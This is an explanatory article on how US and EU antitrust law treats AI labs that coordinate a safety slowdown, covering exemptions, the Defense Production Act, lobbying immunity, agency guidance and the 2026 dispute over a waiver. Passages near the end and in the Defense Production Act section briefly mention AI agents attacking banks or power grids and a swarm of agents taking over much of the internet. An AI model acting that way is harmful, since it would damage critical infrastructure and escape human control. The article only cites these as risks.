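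American courts sometimes find that a federal regulatory scheme displaces antitrust law even though Congress never said so. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused banks of imposing unlawful conditions on buyers of newly issued shares. The Supreme Court dismissed the antitrust claims because the securities regulator had authority over the conduct and actively used it, and because conflicting court decisions could have disrupted its work. Courts require the two sets of rules to be clearly incompatible, so an AI regulator that could only collect reports would probably not displace antitrust law.

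EU law accepts compulsion as a defence when national law leaves companies no room to compete, but a member state cannot use this to set up a cartel. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a consortium of Italian match manufacturers that national law had long required to share out production. It held that Italy's competition authority had to disregard a national law that conflicted with the treaty. The authority could not punish the companies for what the law had forced them to do in the past, but they would lose this protection once its decision to disregard the law became final. It is therefore legally safer for a European government to ban a dangerous model itself than to order the sellers to agree among themselves.

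### Supervision by a US state

A US state can also replace competition with its own policy. The Supreme Court established this in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), when it upheld a California programme that restricted how many raisins growers could sell. More than 90% of the raisins left the state, so most of the people who paid the higher price had no vote in California. A state's AI policy would likewise affect subscribers in other states who have no vote there.

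Private companies can rely on a state's policy of displacing competition only if the state clearly expresses that policy and actively supervises what the companies do. The Court set out these two conditions in a 1980 case about wine prices. California failed the second because it enforced the resale prices that producers chose but never reviewed whether they were reasonable.

The state must actually supervise the conduct. In 1992 the Court refused to accept a system in which title insurers' joint rates took effect unless the state objected, because officials had hardly checked the rates. In 2015 it ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Practising dentists controlled the board, and no disinterested official supervised its decision.

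If California wanted to protect a pause by Cedar and Elm, it would have to pass a law allowing such pauses and appoint an official who understood the test results. That official would have to review each pause and have the power to shorten or reject it. A committee of lab executives would not qualify, even if the state gave it official status. Congress could override even a well-designed scheme, just as it overturned the waivers behind California's truck rules.

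### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a federal route that already exists. Section 708 allows companies to make "voluntary agreements" that would otherwise break antitrust law, if they help to provide for national defence. The procedure has several steps:

1. An authorised federal official finds a threat to national defence or preparedness and obtains the Attorney General's approval to begin talks, after consulting the chairman of the FTC.
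2. The companies negotiate at meetings that the government announces and attends, with a record of what they say.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary.
4. The Attorney General, again after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that doing without an agreement would not work either.

Companies that then keep to the terms have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under state law. They must prove that their conduct fell within the agreement, and they lose the defence if the other side shows that they acted to break antitrust law. An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in August 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of protective equipment and other medical goods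 during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so guarding against attacks by AI agents on banks or power networks might qualify. Officials have mostly used these agreements to increase the supply of things such as masks or shipping capacity. An agreement to hold back advanced AI would be unusual, and an opponent could argue that slowing American labs weakens national defence. The labs would also need support from the administration, which has shown little enthusiasm for the idea.

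Unlike a private deal, the procedure would protect Cedar and Elm's talks as well as the resulting agreement, as long as they followed the rules. Others would also not have to guess from social media posts what the two had promised each other.

### Asking the government for rules together

Antitrust law lets competitors jointly ask a government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. Lawyers call this protection *Noerr-Pennington*, after two Supreme Court cases. In the 1961 case, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would restrict trucking. In the 1965 case, large coal companies and a miners' union had allegedly lobbied for higher minimum wages at coal suppliers to drive out smaller mines. The Court held that antitrust law does not apply to genuine attempts to influence government, whatever the motive.

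This rule protects both the AI workers' petition of July 2026 and Amodei's proposals for legislation. According to Fortune, even the subscribers suing the labs don't object to such requests. The rule doesn't protect sham lobbying, such as when a company files baseless objections only to tie up a competitor in proceedings.

It also doesn't cover a restraint that companies use to put pressure on the government. In 1983 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense, jointly refused to take new cases until the city paid them more, which it soon did. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal per se, even though the lawyers wanted to change the law and many people thought they deserved a raise. The lawyers had restrained competition themselves to get the law they wanted, whereas in the railroads' case any harm to competition would have come from the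 law itself.

AI labs could therefore ask Congress together for a speed limit. They could not safely agree to stop releasing models until Congress passed one.

### Letters and guidelines

Companies that can't get immunity can still ask an agency for its view of their plans. To get a business review letter from the Justice Department, they must describe those plans fully and wait for an answer before they act. The Department can later change its position, though it says it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. It normally publishes the request and its reply, which may deter a lab that would have to describe its unreleased models.

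The FTC also issues advisory opinions. If the Commission withdraws an opinion it has given, it will not take action against a company for relying on that opinion in good faith, provided the company disclosed the relevant facts and stops promptly after the withdrawal. An opinion from the FTC's staff gives less security because it doesn't bind the Commission.

Guidelines reach more companies than individual approvals do, because nobody has to apply for them. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, issued in 2000, they said they would not normally challenge collaborations with up to 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and have since asked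 for comments on a replacement. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

Writing in Lawfare in March 2026, Felstead proposed new guidance committing the antitrust agencies to assess good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would be useful for joint testing. The old 20% threshold would have been too low to cover a slowdown by the leading labs.

The European Commission can also give informal guidance on new or unresolved questions. It relaxed the conditions for this in 2022, and in July 2025 it sent a guidance letter to port terminal operators that wanted to buy electric equipment jointly. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has an "open-door policy" for companies planning environmental agreements, and does not expect to fine companies that discussed their plans with it and heard no objection. The policy does not cover AI safety agreements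 unless they have an environmental purpose.

None of these letters or guidelines binds a court hearing a private claim:

| Protection | Who grants it | Does it defeat a private antitrust suit? |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Yes, for the conduct it covers |
| Compulsory federal rule | Congress or a regulator | Usually, if companies do only what it requires |
| Supervised state policy | A US state | Yes, under federal antitrust law |
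| Defense Production Act agreement | A federal official and the Attorney General | Yes, if companies keep to its terms |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | No |
| Advisory opinion | FTC | No |
| Agency guidelines | Both agencies | No, though a judge may find them persuasive |
| EU guidance letter | European Commission | No |

### The dispute over a waiver in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic asked regulators only for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. By September 2026 Amodei wanted government support as well, because he considered some of the coordination needed for pacing "legally challenging". He wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of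 something going seriously wrong.

Amodei suggested a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, but his plan also called for limits on the rate of progress. The companies would have needed further legal protection before adopting those limits, unless he meant the waiver to cover them too, which would have made it broader than he described.

Stan reports that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. Ordinary safety cooperation may need neither, but a company that discusses with its rivals how fast to develop models takes a much bigger antitrust risk without them.

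The first public response from a senior antitrust official was hostile. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that FTC chair Ferguson said at Georgetown University on 15 September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to entry that would protect their position, and said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

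The administration later went further and called the AI companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", business slang for building an advantage that keeps competitors away, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By this account, the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had called for a narrow one, so the two sides disagreed about how broad the request was.

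Critics of the AI industry who disagree with the administration on much else also opposed the exemption. Hanley and Rao dismissed the request as a ruse, but they did not want to end all discussion between the labs and proposed a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". The Defense Production Act offers one example of a strict structure, with an official in the room, advance notice and a record of what the companies say. Without a statute, such precautions would not give the labs immunity, but they would make it harder to turn a discussion of dangerous tests into one about launch dates.

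### What the antitrust experts preferred

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of them opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. It published their answers anonymously and without a count, so it is useful mainly for the experts' arguments.

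Some thought existing law was enough, and one suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns without any change to it. Several others wanted business review letters or advisory opinions, and one of them asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Another agreed that a letter would suit the issue but had little confidence in the current agencies.

The expert who gave the most detailed answer questioned whether antitrust law can allow whatever restrictions safety requires. That would mean weighing lost competition against a benefit unrelated to competition, which the Supreme Court arguably ruled out in *Professional Engineers*. The expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because Congress might write rules that technology soon made obsolete, and an agency can amend or withdraw its guidance more easily.

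That flexibility is much less attractive to a company that needs protection, because an agency can withdraw its guidance while a lab is halfway through a six-month pause. If *Professional Engineers* prevents a court from considering safety as a justification, guidance can't change that. The agencies could decide not to sue over a slowdown, but a subscriber could still sue for treble damages under the same precedent.

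The experts' preference therefore makes most sense for shared tests and warnings. A court would probably allow these anyway, and the main obstacle to them is uncertainty. For a real limit on how fast labs improve their models, the choice is closer to a statute or no agreement.

### Does legal fear block safety work?

The case for an exemption is weak if the labs can already do most of what they need. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Miller is a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, a firm that advises companies on such questions. OpenAI had also worked with its rivals for weeks, so legal fear had not prevented all contact. But the companies may have avoided the subjects that worried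 their lawyers most.

However, four subscribers sued within a week of the essay. A lab's lawyer can now cite a real case when advising executives to avoid a meeting. One of the Chamber's experts who rejected an exemption still accepted that the lack of one might discourage useful cooperation.

The labs could test the claim fairly easily by asking for a business review letter about one specific project, such as testing each other's unreleased models. If the Department cleared the project and the labs went ahead, fear of the agencies had probably been holding them back. If they still hesitated, the reason might be fear of private suits or a wish to keep secrets from rivals.

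### Would the leading labs gain?

Ferguson's suspicion is economically sound. Suppose four labs together earn $400 million a year when they compete, and would earn $1 billion if they slowed down together and spent less on research. A newcomer that could win a tenth of the higher profits would gain $100 million a year by entering the market, and its faster progress would soon force the others to speed up. If new regulations cost the newcomer $120 million a year, it would stay out. The four labs could then use the exemption to slow down together without a new competitor forcing them to speed up again.

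But a sincere safety plan would need the same two things. A slowdown does little good if a newcomer can build the dangerous model instead, so the labs would want rules that bind newcomers too. We therefore can't tell from a request for both whether a company wants safety or profit. In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court told industries with doubts about competition to take them to Congress, so it would be strange to treat a company's doing so as proof of bad faith.

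The details of the request would be better evidence of whether the labs want to limit competition. Rules for only the most capable models would not affect most start-ups, but a licence requirement for every developer would cover them too. A cartel would also have less use for an exemption with a short time limit and an outside supervisor than for one that let the labs decide when to resume.

### Could regulation replace a private agreement?

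Some opponents of an exemption take the danger seriously and want the government to address it directly. One of the Chamber's experts thought the major developers had shown that their incentives would not keep people safe, and concluded that AI needed regulation in advance. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He argues that regulation shapes those incentives, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

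Amodei moved some way towards this position with the legislation he outlined in November. In the same essay, he called a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave an example of competition improving safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Where this works, safety can improve without a law or an agreement.

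The best argument for a private agreement is that it could take effect sooner than a law. In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet, and Congress may need longer than that to write a law and set up a regulator. A temporary antitrust exemption could let the labs cooperate in the meantime. Its supporters would have to explain why Congress could pass an exemption quickly but not a simple limit on how fast labs develop AI. One possible answer is that the labs already know how to test their models, whereas a regulator would first have to hire people who do.

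Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that before the September dispute senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The exemption had not become law when the subscribers sued on 18 September, according to their complaint. Just Security's contributors have also worked on a bill to protect security cooperation.

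Neither the European Commission nor Britain's competition authority appears to have taken a public position on whether AI developers may slow down together. Either could apply its own law to an American agreement that affected its market. A waiver from Congress would end a claim like the subscribers' only if it covered what the companies had done. The waiver would not bind the Commission, so labs that sell in Europe would still have to satisfy Article 101(3).
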